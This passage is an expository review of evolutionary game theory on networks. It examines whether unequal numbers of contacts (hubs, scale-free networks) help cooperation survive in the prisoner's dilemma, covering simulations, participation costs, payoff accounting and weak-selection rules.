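# How cooperation and network structure shape each other: unequal numbers of contacts and the survival of cooperation

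## The game, the network and the proposed feedback loop

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy or inherit successful ones. Biologists developed it to study conflict between animals, and economists, sociologists and physicists now use it too. Cooperation is one of its oldest puzzles. Helpers give something up, so selection should eliminate them, yet people and animals often help one another.

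In the simplest models, every individual can meet every other. Real individuals have a limited set of contacts, and they can change it, as people do when they leave a bad business partner. According to *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), the first models in which players change both their behaviour and their contacts appeared in 2001 and 2002. Several later models suggest a feedback loop in which cooperators earn more and so attract contacts, the contacts become concentrated on a few players, and that inequality protects cooperation. If the loop works, it explains both why cooperation lasts and why a few people in many social networks have far more contacts than the rest.

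### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its contact, while a defector accepts such benefits and gives none. The table shows what the player choosing the row earns.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
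|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defecting then earns more whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), so a selfish player defects. Two selfish players therefore get P each, although both would get R if they cooperated. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

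Researchers mostly use one of two simplified versions of the game. In one, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and only the ratio b/c matters. The other, the weak prisoner's dilemma, sets R = 1 and P = S = 0, which leaves T, usually between 1 and 2, as the only parameter. It is called "weak" because P no longer exceeds S, so a player facing a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. According to Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), the weak version played on a lattice does not differ qualitatively from a game in which S is slightly below P.

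Two related games also come up often. In the snowdrift game S exceeds P, so a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting too. In the stag hunt R exceeds T, and the only risk of cooperating is that the other player defects. Results for one of these games often do not hold for another.

Now suppose that players in a large population meet at random and that a fraction f of them cooperate. In the b/c version a defector earns bf per meeting on average, and a cooperator earns bf − c. The gap is c, however many cooperators there are. For general payoffs, Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, start from the assumption that a strategy grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average, and arrive at this rate of change for f:

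df/dt = f(1 − f)[(R − T)f + (S − P)(1 − f)]

Both terms in the square brackets are negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so f falls from any starting point below 1 until no cooperators remain. A population of pure cooperators would stay as it is, but a single defector would be enough to start this decline. In the weak version, the right-hand side simplifies to f²(1 − f)(1 − T), which is still negative whenever T is above 1. With T = 1.5 and half the population cooperating, cooperators average 0.5 per meeting and defectors 0.75.

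### Copying on a network

On a network, each player plays the game only with its own contacts instead of with players met at random, and in most models it makes the same choice towards all of them. Players then update by imitation, meaning that a player may copy the strategy of a contact who earned more. Under the strictest rule, copy-the-best, every player adopts the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its contacts. Under less strict rules, a player compares itself with one randomly chosen contact and copies it with a probability that grows with the difference in payoff. Some rules add noise, so a player occasionally copies a contact who earned less.

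Eguíluz and colleagues give a small example with five cooperators, one defector and T = 1.3. The defector has two contacts, both cooperators, and earns 2.6. The highest-earning cooperator has three cooperating contacts and earns 3. One of the defector's contacts is also linked to that cooperator, so it keeps cooperating. The other has no contact that earns more than the defector, so it switches to defection. This halves the original defector's payoff to 1.3, because only one of its two contacts still cooperates.

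A network alone does not guarantee that cooperation survives. When players are arranged in a row, each with two contacts, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 in the weak game, while the defector earns at least T. Szabó and Fáth conclude that cooperators on a row must die out under any imitation rule. That holds when players compare themselves with one contact at a time. Under copy-the-best, however, an isolated block of three cooperators survives for any T below 2, because the cooperator at each end sees the middle one earning 2. Small differences in the copying rule repeatedly decide the outcome in this literature.

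Cooperators can support each other more easily on a lattice. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid, let them copy the highest earner nearby, and found that cooperators could survive indefinitely in compact clusters. In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) calculates the payoffs for the smallest robust cluster, a 3 × 3 block surrounded by defectors, where each player's contacts are the eight squares around it. The central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The highest-earning defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, the side cooperators earn more than every defector and the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks, because all eight outer cooperators have the centre as a contact and the centre still earns more than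 any defector near them.

### Measuring how unequal the contacts are

Every player on such a lattice has eight contacts. In other networks the number varies from player to player, and the feedback loop depends on that variation. A player's degree is its number of contacts, and a network's degree distribution gives the share of players with each degree. The variance of this distribution, the average squared distance from the mean degree, is the usual measure of degree heterogeneity. A hub is a player with a degree far above average.

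In a ring of ten players, each linked to the player on either side, there are ten links, every player has degree 2, and the variance in degree is 0. The same ten links can be rearranged so that nine connect one player, the hub, to each of the others, and the tenth joins two of those others. The hub then has degree 9, two players have degree 2 and seven have degree 1. The mean is still 2, but the squared distances from it are now 49 for the hub, 0 for the two players with degree 2 and 1 for each of the remaining seven. These add up to 56, and dividing by the ten players gives a variance of 5.6.

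Papers rescale this quantity in different ways. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2004), in *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, divide the variance by the mean degree. Eguíluz and colleagues, largely the same team, divide the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean and use nearly the same symbol, so the two are easy to confuse. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) divides the mean of the squared degrees by the square of the mean degree. The table gives all of them for the two small networks and, for comparison, for a very large network with the same mean degree whose links are placed at random.

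| Measure | Ring | One hub | Large random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Variance ÷ mean (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 0 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Standard deviation ÷ mean (Eguíluz and colleagues) | 0 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared degree ÷ squared mean (*Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*) | 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In a scale-free network the degree distribution follows a power law, meaning that the share of players with k contacts is proportional to k raised to a negative power, most often between −2 and −3. This share falls slowly enough with k that very large hubs can occur. The best-known way to generate such networks is preferential attachment, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed in 1999. The network grows one player at a time, and newcomers tend to link to players who already have many links. In a large network grown this way with a mean degree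 of 4, about one player in seventy has twenty contacts or more, compared with about one in a hundred million in a random network with the same mean.

A model in which players have different numbers of contacts must specify how to measure their earnings when others decide whom to copy. Accumulated payoff is the sum of a player's earnings over all its contacts, and averaged payoff is that sum divided by the number of contacts. In the weak game, a cooperating hub with six cooperators among its nine contacts has an accumulated payoff of 6 and an averaged payoff of 0.67, while a cooperator whose two contacts both cooperate has an accumulated payoff of 2 and an averaged payoff of 1. The hub therefore looks more successful by accumulated payoff, and the other cooperator by averaged payoff.

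### The loop as three claims

In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008) explicitly describe the feedback loop for a model in which newcomers prefer to link to players with high payoffs. They argue that some cooperation must exist before degrees become unequal, and that unequal degrees then sustain cooperators who would otherwise lose. Their argument has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

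The first step of the proposed loop is that cooperators gain payoff and contacts. Supporting it would require following cooperators and defectors over time and finding that cooperators' degrees grow faster because of how they behave. A rise in the total number of cooperators would not be enough, nor would the existence of a few rich ones. In the final states of the model by Eguíluz and colleagues, the highest earners are cooperators, but the average defector earns more than the average cooperator. A result from Poncela and colleagues fits the step even less well. While their network is growing and T is high, the largest hubs are mostly defectors, and cooperators are most common among players of intermediate degree.

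The next claim is that these gains raise degree heterogeneity. *Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics* (Fu and colleagues, 2007) found that the variance in degree rose once players started to change contacts. But preferential attachment produces hubs even without a game, so a better test keeps the linking rule and removes the cooperators. Poncela and colleagues reason that if everybody defected, all payoffs would be zero, newcomers would link at random and no hubs could form. This is correct for their payoffs, but it depends on P, the payoff for mutual defection, being exactly 0. If mutual defection gave even a small positive payoff, defectors with many contacts would accumulate more than defectors with few, newcomers would prefer them, and hubs would grow without any cooperation.

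The last step is that degree heterogeneity favours cooperation. A clean test compares fixed networks that have the same number of players and links but different variance in the number of contacts. In the ten-player network with one hub, suppose that T = 1.5, players follow copy-the-best, and the hub and three of its single-link contacts cooperate. The hub earns 3, every defector earns 1.5, and after one round everybody cooperates. On the ring, four neighbouring cooperators would stay four. If the hub had started as a defector with the same three cooperating contacts, everybody would have defected after one round, so the outcome depends heavily on what hubs do.

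Larger simulations on fixed scale-free networks follow the same design. Poncela and colleagues (2007), in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, varied networks gradually from random to scale-free and found that cooperation changed smoothly. Results also depend on the copying rule. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, report that under copy-the-best, unequal degrees reduce cooperation in the stag hunt, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma seems to peak on networks with finite variance. *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014) finds that when players remember past payoffs, they cooperate more on random networks than on scale-free ones, especially when T is high.

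The loop closes only if all three claims hold in the same model. Cooperation and variance in degree often rise together when players change contacts, but partner choice could be driving both. *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2009) describes a model in which a player who copies a new strategy loses all its links except the one to the player it copied, and everyone gains new random links from time to time. The degree distribution stays close to that of a random network whether cooperators or defectors take over, so variance cannot explain which strategy wins there. The most informative experiment on the loop therefore interrupts it, for instance by keeping degrees equal while players still choose their partners, and checks whether cooperation falls.

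### Arising and lasting

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, however many contacts it has, so players who copy success will not copy it. Simulations usually avoid this problem by starting with many cooperators (half the players in Segovia-Martin's runs, 60% in those of Eguíluz and colleagues), so they mostly test whether cooperation survives rather than how it starts.

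On Segovia-Martin's lattice, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators can survive up to T = 8/3, yet the share of cooperators across the grid drops from 43% at T = 1.60 to about 0.02% at T = 1.67, because hardly any complete blocks form from a random start. Chance matters on changing networks too. With T = 1.6 and slow changes of partner, Eguíluz and colleagues saw 6% of their runs with 10,000 players collapse into universal defection, but 80% of those with 1,000 players. Zimmermann and colleagues report that starting with fewer cooperators makes collapse more likely. On fixed networks with unequal degrees, the starting point seems to matter less. In the 2007 paper by Poncela and colleagues, the share of players who settle into permanent cooperation depends little, if at all, on how many cooperated at the start.

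Mathematicians study the origin of cooperation more precisely by putting a single cooperator into a population of N − 1 defectors, allowing some randomness in who copies whom, and calculating the probability of fixation, meaning that the cooperator's strategy takes over the whole population. A strategy with no effect on anyone's payoff would reach fixation with probability 1/N, and selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's probability is higher.

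## Simulated cooperation on a fixed scale-free network, and what costly contacts do to it

In the simulations used to argue that unequal degrees help cooperation, players on a fixed network change their strategies but never their contacts, so partner choice cannot explain changes in cooperation. The best-known simulations are in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), by Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco. They grew networks of 10,000 players by preferential attachment, with an average degree of 4, made a random half of the players cooperators, and had everyone play the weak prisoner's dilemma.

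After each round, every player compares its accumulated payoff with that of one randomly chosen contact. If the contact (y) earned more, the player (x) copies it with probability

(E_y − E_x) / [k(T − S)]

where E is the accumulated payoff and k is the larger of the two players' degrees. T − S is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single game, so the divisor keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In the weak game S is 0 and the divisor is simply kT. Because of k, a hub changes its strategy slowly unless the difference in earnings is large.

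Over most of the range of T from 1 to 2, more than 80% of the players ended up cooperating. Santos and Pacheco then altered the network to see what this result depended on. Cooperation fell when newcomers linked to existing players uniformly at random instead of favouring those with many links. It also fell when the researchers removed the direct links between hubs.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), extended the comparison to the whole range of snowdrift and stag-hunt games. They set R = 1 and P = 0, varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, and averaged 100 runs for each combination. They also shuffled some of the scale-free networks by repeatedly swapping the ends of two randomly chosen links. Shuffling keeps each player's number of contacts the same but removes the tendency of the oldest and largest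 hubs to be linked to each other.

| Game | Everyone meets everyone | Scale-free, shuffled | Scale-free, as grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T > 1, S < 0) | Cooperators die out | Cooperators survive if S is slightly negative | Cooperators survive at lower S, even when T is high |
| Snowdrift (T > 1, S > 0) | Both strategies coexist | Cooperators dominate at every T | Defectors die out |
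| Stag hunt (T < 1, S < 0) | Cooperators die out if S is below T − 1 | Some cooperators survive below that line | Cooperators take over where the two strategies coexisted after shuffling |

Cooperation rose even on networks whose degrees varied only mildly, and the results were the same for populations of 100 and 100,000. This is good evidence that unequal degrees can favour cooperation. But cooperation differs between the networks in the last two columns, even though they have the same degree distribution. A process that produces hubs may therefore help cooperators less than these simulations suggest if those hubs are not linked to each other.

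In all three games, a low S harmed cooperators more than a high T did. The weak prisoner's dilemma fixes S at 0, so it leaves out the more harmful of the two.

### Why cooperating hubs last and defecting hubs do not

Suppose T = 1.5 and a cooperating hub has ten contacts, five of whom cooperate. The hub earns 5. One of its defecting contacts has only two contacts, the hub and another cooperator, and earns 2 × 1.5 = 3. If this defector compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with probability (5 − 3)/(10 × 1.5) = 2/15. The defector averages 1.5 per game and the hub 0.5, so the hub earns more in total only because it plays ten games and the defector plays two.

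If the defector switches, the hub has six cooperating contacts and earns 6, so the four remaining defectors become more likely to copy the hub. Once nine of the ten contacts cooperate, the last defector would need at least seven cooperating contacts to earn more than the hub.

If the hub instead defects and has the same five cooperating contacts, it earns 7.5 at first, and its contacts copy it even more readily than they would copy a cooperating hub. A cooperator who earns 1, for instance, copies it with probability 6.5/15, or 43%. But each contact that switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5, and once all ten contacts defect the hub earns nothing. Being copied therefore lowers a defecting hub's payoff, whereas it raises a cooperating hub's.

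A defecting hub that earns nothing can still keep defecting for a long time. Suppose one of its contacts has two cooperating contacts elsewhere and switches back to cooperation. The contact now earns 2, and the hub earns 1.5 by exploiting it. The hub picks this contact one time in ten and then copies it with probability 0.5/15, so it has a 1 in 300 chance per round of switching to cooperation this way. If the contact is instead another hub with ten contacts, nine of them cooperators, it earns 9. The copying probability is then 7.5/15, and the chance per round is 1 in 20. This helps explain why cooperation suffers when hubs are not linked to each other.

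Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, describe a run with T = 1.5 in which the last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds. The defectors around it soon followed, and the share of cooperators rose quickly to its final level.

*Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* reports that on scale-free networks the permanent cooperators form a single connected group that always contains the largest hubs, while permanent defectors form scattered pockets. When T is above 1.7, the cooperators' group includes every player above a certain degree and almost no one below it. At high T, cooperation on random networks survives only if the initial share of cooperators exceeds a threshold. Scale-free networks have no such threshold, although the final level of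 cooperation still depends somewhat on the initial share.

### A price for every contact

In the example, the hub wins by playing more games. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), Masuda objected that this advantage depends on games having no participation cost. Keeping up a contact takes time and effort, and a player with a hundred contacts must do this a hundred times. Masuda subtracted a participation cost h from every payoff. In the weak game, a cooperator earns 1 − h from another cooperator and −h from a defector, while a defector earns T − h from a cooperator and −h from another defector. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so the game is still a weak prisoner's dilemma.

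Masuda compared two kinds of network with 5,000 players and an average degree of 8. One was scale-free, and in the other every player had exactly eight randomly chosen contacts. Half the players cooperated at the start, and Masuda measured cooperation after 5,000 rounds. When everyone had eight contacts, h made no difference. On the scale-free network, varying h produced three regimes.

When h was below about 0.24, the earlier results held. Players with more contacts earned more, strategies spread from hubs to their contacts, and cooperation was more common than on the network with equal degrees.

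Between about 0.24 and 2, the relation between contacts and earnings reversed. At T = 1.5, earnings fell steadily as degree rose, and hubs changed strategy more often than players with few contacts. The scale-free network still had more cooperation than the equal one for T up to 1.4 at h = 0.3, but only up to 1.1 at h = 0.6, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. This is expected because a cooperator earns at most 1 − h from a contact, so at h = 1 even a hub whose contacts all cooperate earns nothing.

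When the cost of a contact, h, is above about 2, every contact brings a net loss, since even a defector who exploits a cooperator earns T − h, and T is at most 2. Players with few contacts lose the least, so the others copy them, whether they cooperate or defect. Because these players have few contacts to copy from, they rarely change strategy, and some kept their initial one for more than 300,000 rounds. After 5,000 rounds about half the players still cooperated, at every value of T. Masuda treats this as a leftover from the starting conditions and expects the share of cooperators to fall in the very long run.

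In the example, the hub earns 5 − 10h after the cost of its contacts and the defector earns 3 − 2h, so they earn the same at h = 0.25. This is close to Masuda's boundary of 0.24 only by coincidence. If six of the hub's contacts cooperated instead of five, the hub would stay ahead until h = 0.375, and with nine, until h = 0.75. A hub that has converted its contacts can therefore bear a much higher cost than one that is still competing for them.

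Masuda found the same three regimes in the b/c version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, the advantage of scale-free networks disappeared when h was around 1, though cooperation fell less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

The objection also applies to models in which players choose their contacts. Masuda points out that all such models published up to then had assumed low-cost contacts, and that if contacts were very costly, everybody should cut their links and live alone. Even at moderate cost, a cooperator gains from a new contact only if that contact cooperates. In the weak game, the cooperator earns 1 − h from a cooperating contact but loses h on a defecting one. Attracting contacts therefore helps cooperators only if enough of those contacts cooperate.

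### Why a constant matters only when degrees differ

A cost that every player bears in every game, whatever their strategy, can change the outcome on a network, although it does not in a population where everyone meets everyone. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) show why in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*.

Add a constant β to all four payoffs. A participation cost is the case β = −h. A player with degree k_x plays k_x games, so its accumulated payoff rises by βk_x, and that of its contact y rises by βk_y. The difference that decides who copies whom changes from E_y − E_x to

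E_y − E_x + β(k_y − k_x)

If the two players have the same degree, the new term is zero and the copying probability stays the same. Otherwise, the term favours the player with more contacts when β is positive and the player with fewer when β is negative. In the example, k_y − k_x is 8, so a cost h changes the copying probability from 2/15 to (2 − 8h)/15, which reaches zero at h = 0.25. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number does not change the copying probability, because the divisor in the copying formula is multiplied by the same number.

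Researchers usually set P = 0 to reduce the number of parameters, which is harmless in most of evolutionary game theory. Santos and colleagues do the same, and state in a footnote that adding a constant to the payoffs does not affect their copying rule. This is true when all players have the same degree, but not on their scale-free networks, where setting P = 0 assumes that a link between two defectors does not lower either one's payoff.

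Luthi and colleagues tested the size of the effect with 4,900 players in the snowdrift game. When they lowered every payoff by 1, scale-free networks had less cooperation than a square grid. When they raised every payoff by 1, scale-free networks did little better than random ones, and the results varied greatly from run to run.

Raising the payoffs sets P to 1, so a hub with ten defecting contacts earns 10 instead of 0. A defecting hub therefore still earns well after its contacts copy it, and can last as well as a cooperating one. This would explain why the runs differed so much, since the result would depend on which strategy the largest hubs happened to hold. Masuda counts payments for taking part, which are negative costs, among the conditions that favour cooperation on scale-free networks, but the result of Luthi and colleagues suggests that this cannot be relied on when the payments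 are large. Hubs protect cooperation best when a link between two defectors earns each defector roughly nothing.

### Averaged payoffs

If players compare averaged payoffs, adding a constant no longer matters, because it shifts everyone's average equally. But the hub also loses its lead. In the example, the hub averages 0.5 and the defector 1.5. The copying formula now divides the difference by T − S alone, so a hub that compares itself with this defector switches to defection with probability 1/1.5, or 2/3.

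More cooperating contacts would not protect the hub, because a cooperator can never average more than 1. A defector whose only contact is a cooperating hub averages T, which is higher. Every hub on a scale-free network is likely to have a few such poorly connected contacts, and a single defector among them could lead the hub to defect.

Szolnoki and colleagues scored each player as w times its accumulated payoff plus 1 − w times its averaged payoff, and varied w. The hub in the example scores 0.5 + 4.5w and the defector 1.5 + 1.5w, so the hub scores higher if w is above 1/3. In the simulations, cooperation declined steadily as w fell. Cooperators dominated for all T from 1 to 2 when payoffs were fully accumulated, but practically died out above T = 1.2 when payoffs were fully averaged, much as they do when everyone has the same number of contacts.

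At T = 1.5, the largest hubs were the last players to give up cooperation as w fell, and they mostly cooperated even when w was close to 0. Strategies spread mainly from players with many contacts to players with few at every w above 0, and in the opposite direction when w was 0. Large hubs have so many contacts that even a small weight on accumulated payoffs puts them ahead. However, hubs switched strategy much more often at low w, and Szolnoki and colleagues argue that hubs which keep changing cannot spread cooperation to their contacts.

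Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, removed the advantage of having many contacts in another way, by letting each simulated player earn its payoff from a single game with one randomly chosen contact. They ran the b/c game, the snowdrift game and a stag-hunt-type game on networks of 10,000 players. In all three games, the long-run share of cooperators, averaged over the full range of costs, was highest when everybody had the same number of contacts and lowest on scale-free networks, though the differences were mostly small. In the b/c game, cooperation survived on every type of network roughly when b/c exceeded the average number of contacts minus 1, which is close to the mathematical result for weak selection.

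The table shows the example under each of these ways of counting. The last row uses the b/c game, with a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5.

| Payoffs | Cooperating hub | Defector | Who may copy whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, no participation cost | 5 | 3 | Defector copies hub (2/15) |
| Accumulated, h = 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Neither |
| Accumulated, h = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Hub copies defector (2/15) |
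| Averaged | 0.5 | 1.5 | Hub copies defector (2/3) |
| Accumulated, b/c game | 2.5 | 3 | Hub copies defector (1/40) |

### When cooperating itself costs something per contact

In the weak game, a cooperating hub loses nothing on its defecting contacts, but in the b/c game it incurs the cost c for every contact, including defectors. The hub in the example then earns 5b − 10c and the defector 2b, so the hub earns more only if b/c is above 10/3. With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the ratio is 3, and the hub falls behind even without a participation cost. The cost c affects hubs in the same way as a participation cost, except that a defecting hub does not incur c.

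Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, compared the two games in a population of 5,000 players who all began as defectors. Cooperators appeared only through random switches, with a 0.5% chance each time a player could change strategy. The networks were scale-free and shuffled, so hubs had no special tendency to link to each other.

In the weak game with accumulated payoffs, cooperators invaded. With T = 1.2 and an average degree of 8, successful invasions were largely over within 300 to 400 rounds. They began when a few cooperators happened to appear close together, and players of almost any degree could then spread cooperation. At T above about 1.8, cooperators often failed to take over the hubs, and the unequal degrees no longer helped them.

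With averaged payoffs there was much less cooperation than with accumulated payoffs, and it spread mainly from players with few contacts. This gap narrowed as the average degree rose from 4 to 16. Cooperation fell with accumulated payoffs, because a new cooperator on a denser network has more defectors around it, and rose with averaged payoffs, because scattered cooperators were more likely to be linked to one another. Santos and Pacheco had found no such decline with accumulated payoffs. Ichinose and Sayama attribute the difference to Santos and Pacheco's simulations starting with half the players cooperating, in which case more links make it easier for cooperators to find each other from the start.

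In the b/c game, cooperation collapsed with either way of counting. Ichinose and Sayama set the cost to the benefit minus 1, and the pattern from the weak game appeared only at a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 0.1, a ratio of 11. This seriously limits the 2005 result, because it suggests that hubs can spread initially rare cooperation when cooperators lose little or nothing to defectors, but do so poorly otherwise. Some of the shortfall may come from the steady, low rate of random switches in Ichinose and Sayama's populations, which breaks up groups of cooperators and was absent from Santos and Pacheco's simulations.

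### The case for adding payoffs up

Defenders of accumulated payoffs argue that a player's number of contacts is a real part of its success. Santos and colleagues write that individuals take part in different numbers of interactions, and that cooperators benefit by taking part in many cooperative ones. Averaging payoffs removes this benefit by definition, so a trader with a hundred good customers would count as no more successful than a trader with one.

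Luthi and colleagues accept that an average makes sense if time is limited, since somebody with many contacts probably meets each of them less often. They also accept that it roughly captures the cost of maintaining relationships. But they argue that some people clearly do have far more contacts than most, and so have managed to establish and keep them, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities.

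This reply answers the averaging objection better than it answers Masuda, who also used accumulated payoffs, arguing that their meaning is clearer. The existence of hubs shows that some people can maintain many contacts, but not that contacts are free. The hub keeps its lead only if its cost per contact is lower than other players'. If each contact costs the defector in the example 0.5, the defector earns 3 − 1 = 2. The hub stays ahead if its own cost is below 0.3 per contact, because 5 − 10 × 0.3 is also 2. So the argument from social skills can work, but only if the difference in skill is large, and none of these simulations measures that difference.

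Luthi and colleagues also propose a compromise in which they subtract from each payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself (P in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, S in the snowdrift game) and then add up the results over all contacts. A constant added to every payoff now cancels out, because it raises the guaranteed amount equally. Hubs can still earn more than other players, but they can also lose more. With this measure, cooperation on scale-free networks was lower than with plain accumulated payoffs but still higher than on random networks.

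This only partly answers Masuda. In the prisoner's dilemma the subtraction resets P to 0, so it removes a participation cost of any size from the comparison. That is reasonable if players judge their success against what they could not have avoided. But the cost still matters if it uses up food or money that a player needs. Masuda mentions environmental problems and political conflicts as cases where people have to take part and the best available outcome may only be the least bad one.

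*The role of diversity in the evolution of cooperation*, a later review by Santos, Pinheiro and colleagues (2011), extends the argument from the number of contacts to other differences between people. It reports that differences in whom people take as role models and in how much they contribute also raise the chances of cooperation, and concludes that such diversity changes the dilemma that the population as a whole faces. The argument therefore depends less on hubs earning more simply because they play more. Experiments with people on fixed networks address whether people copy high earners in the way all these models assume.

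### How much inequality is best

Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found that the benefit of unequal degrees to cooperators has a limit. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, cooperation rose smoothly as the networks changed from random to scale-free, which seems to support the idea that more inequality always helps, but Pinheiro and Hartmann went further along the same scale.

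They grew networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. Each newcomer linked to two existing players, and the chance of choosing a particular player was proportional to its age raised to a power a. With a = 0 every player was equally likely to be chosen, and larger values favoured the oldest players more strongly. In a very large network grown this way, the share of players with k contacts is proportional to k raised to the power −(1 + a)/a. This exponent is −3 when a = 0.5, the same as in ordinary preferential attachment, and −2 when a = 1.

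Players played the prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T, which is a b/c game with a benefit of T and a cost of T − 1. They compared accumulated payoffs with their contacts and sometimes copied a contact who had earned less. At a selection strength of 0.3, the value Pinheiro and Hartmann examined most closely, a player copies a contact who earned 2 more with probability 65% and one who earned 2 less with probability 35%.

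Almost every run ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so Pinheiro and Hartmann measured how often cooperators won. Cooperators needed a minimum amount of inequality to win, and that minimum was higher in harsher games (those with higher T). As a increased, they had some chance of winning at higher values of T. But the range of T over which they won almost every time was widest for a between 0.6 and 0.9, and shrank at higher a.

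The two studies are compatible, because the networks in the earlier one were never more unequal than those made by ordinary preferential attachment (a = 0.5), which is below the range where Pinheiro and Hartmann found the optimum. The "intermediate" inequality at that optimum is still very high, with a power-law exponent between about −2.7 and −2.1. More inequality is better for making cooperation possible in the harshest games, while less is better for making it reliable in milder ones. Pinheiro and Hartmann report the optimum for low selection strength, so it may not hold when players almost always copy the higher earner.

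The decline happens because a few hubs come to decide the outcome. Where neither strategy was sure to win, Pinheiro and Hartmann found a strong correlation between the best-connected players' starting strategy and the one that took over the population. The starting strategies of players with few or moderately many contacts predicted little. Cooperation also needed enough cooperators besides the hubs at the start.

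Pinheiro and Hartmann note that degrees often become more unequal when players can change their contacts. A feedback loop that kept concentrating contacts on a few players could therefore push inequality past the level that is best for cooperation. Cooperation would then depend on those few players, and if they began as defectors, the inequality would help defection survive instead.

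## Mathematical results for weak selection

The simulations in the previous section start with thousands of cooperators, and earnings determine who copies whom. Mathematicians usually start with a single cooperator instead and calculate its fixation probability, which is its chance of taking over the population. They also tend to assume that payoffs only slightly influence copying. Under these assumptions, unequal degrees usually hurt cooperation.

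Under weak selection, a player with payoff f has fitness 1 + δf, where δ is a small positive number, and others copy it with a probability proportional to that fitness. In the previous section's example, the cooperating hub earns 5 and the defector earns 3. With δ = 0.01, their fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.03, so a player choosing between the two copies the hub 50.5% of the time. Under Santos and Pacheco's rule, by contrast, a player never copies a contact who earned less.

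Theorists accept this restriction because it makes the problem solvable. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, point out that for payoffs of arbitrary strength no fast general method can exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When δ is tiny, theorists can work out how strategies would spread if payoffs did not matter, then add a small correction proportional to δ. In the 2016 paper's simulations, the correction stayed accurate somewhat beyond this limit, including when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

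Without mutation, copying always ends with everybody using the same strategy, so the fixation probability is enough to describe the outcome. Selection is said to favour cooperation when this probability is above 1/N, which is a modest standard. In a population of 100, cooperation counts as favoured if a single cooperator's strategy takes over in 1.1% of cases, even though it disappears in the other 98.9%.

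### The rule for equal degrees

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found the best-known result in this field. They used the b/c game, added up each player's payoffs over all contacts, and let players update by a "death-birth" rule. At each step a random player gives up its strategy, and its contacts compete to fill the place with theirs, in proportion to their fitness. If everybody has k contacts and the population is large, selection favours cooperation when

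b/c > k

The players who compete for a vacant place are all contacts of the same player, so they are two steps apart. Among these rivals, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating contact than a defector, because strategies spread locally and cooperators end up near each other. That extra contact is worth b, while cooperating with k contacts costs kc, so the cooperator has the higher payoff if b exceeds kc.

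In a small population the threshold is higher, at (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For the ring of ten players from the first section, it is 8/3, or about 2.7, instead of 2. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough. This includes populations where everyone meets everyone.

Ohtsuki and colleagues expected the average degree to replace k on unequal networks, but in their own simulations cooperators did worse there than the rule predicts. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) defend the rule as an approximation. They find that the threshold remains the average degree, but that selection affects the outcome less as degrees become more unequal. They also find that if a cooperator splits a fixed contribution among its contacts, instead of contributing c for each one, the threshold becomes the harmonic mean of the degrees. This favours unequal networks,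 because the harmonic mean is below the ordinary mean whenever degrees differ.

### The exact condition for any network

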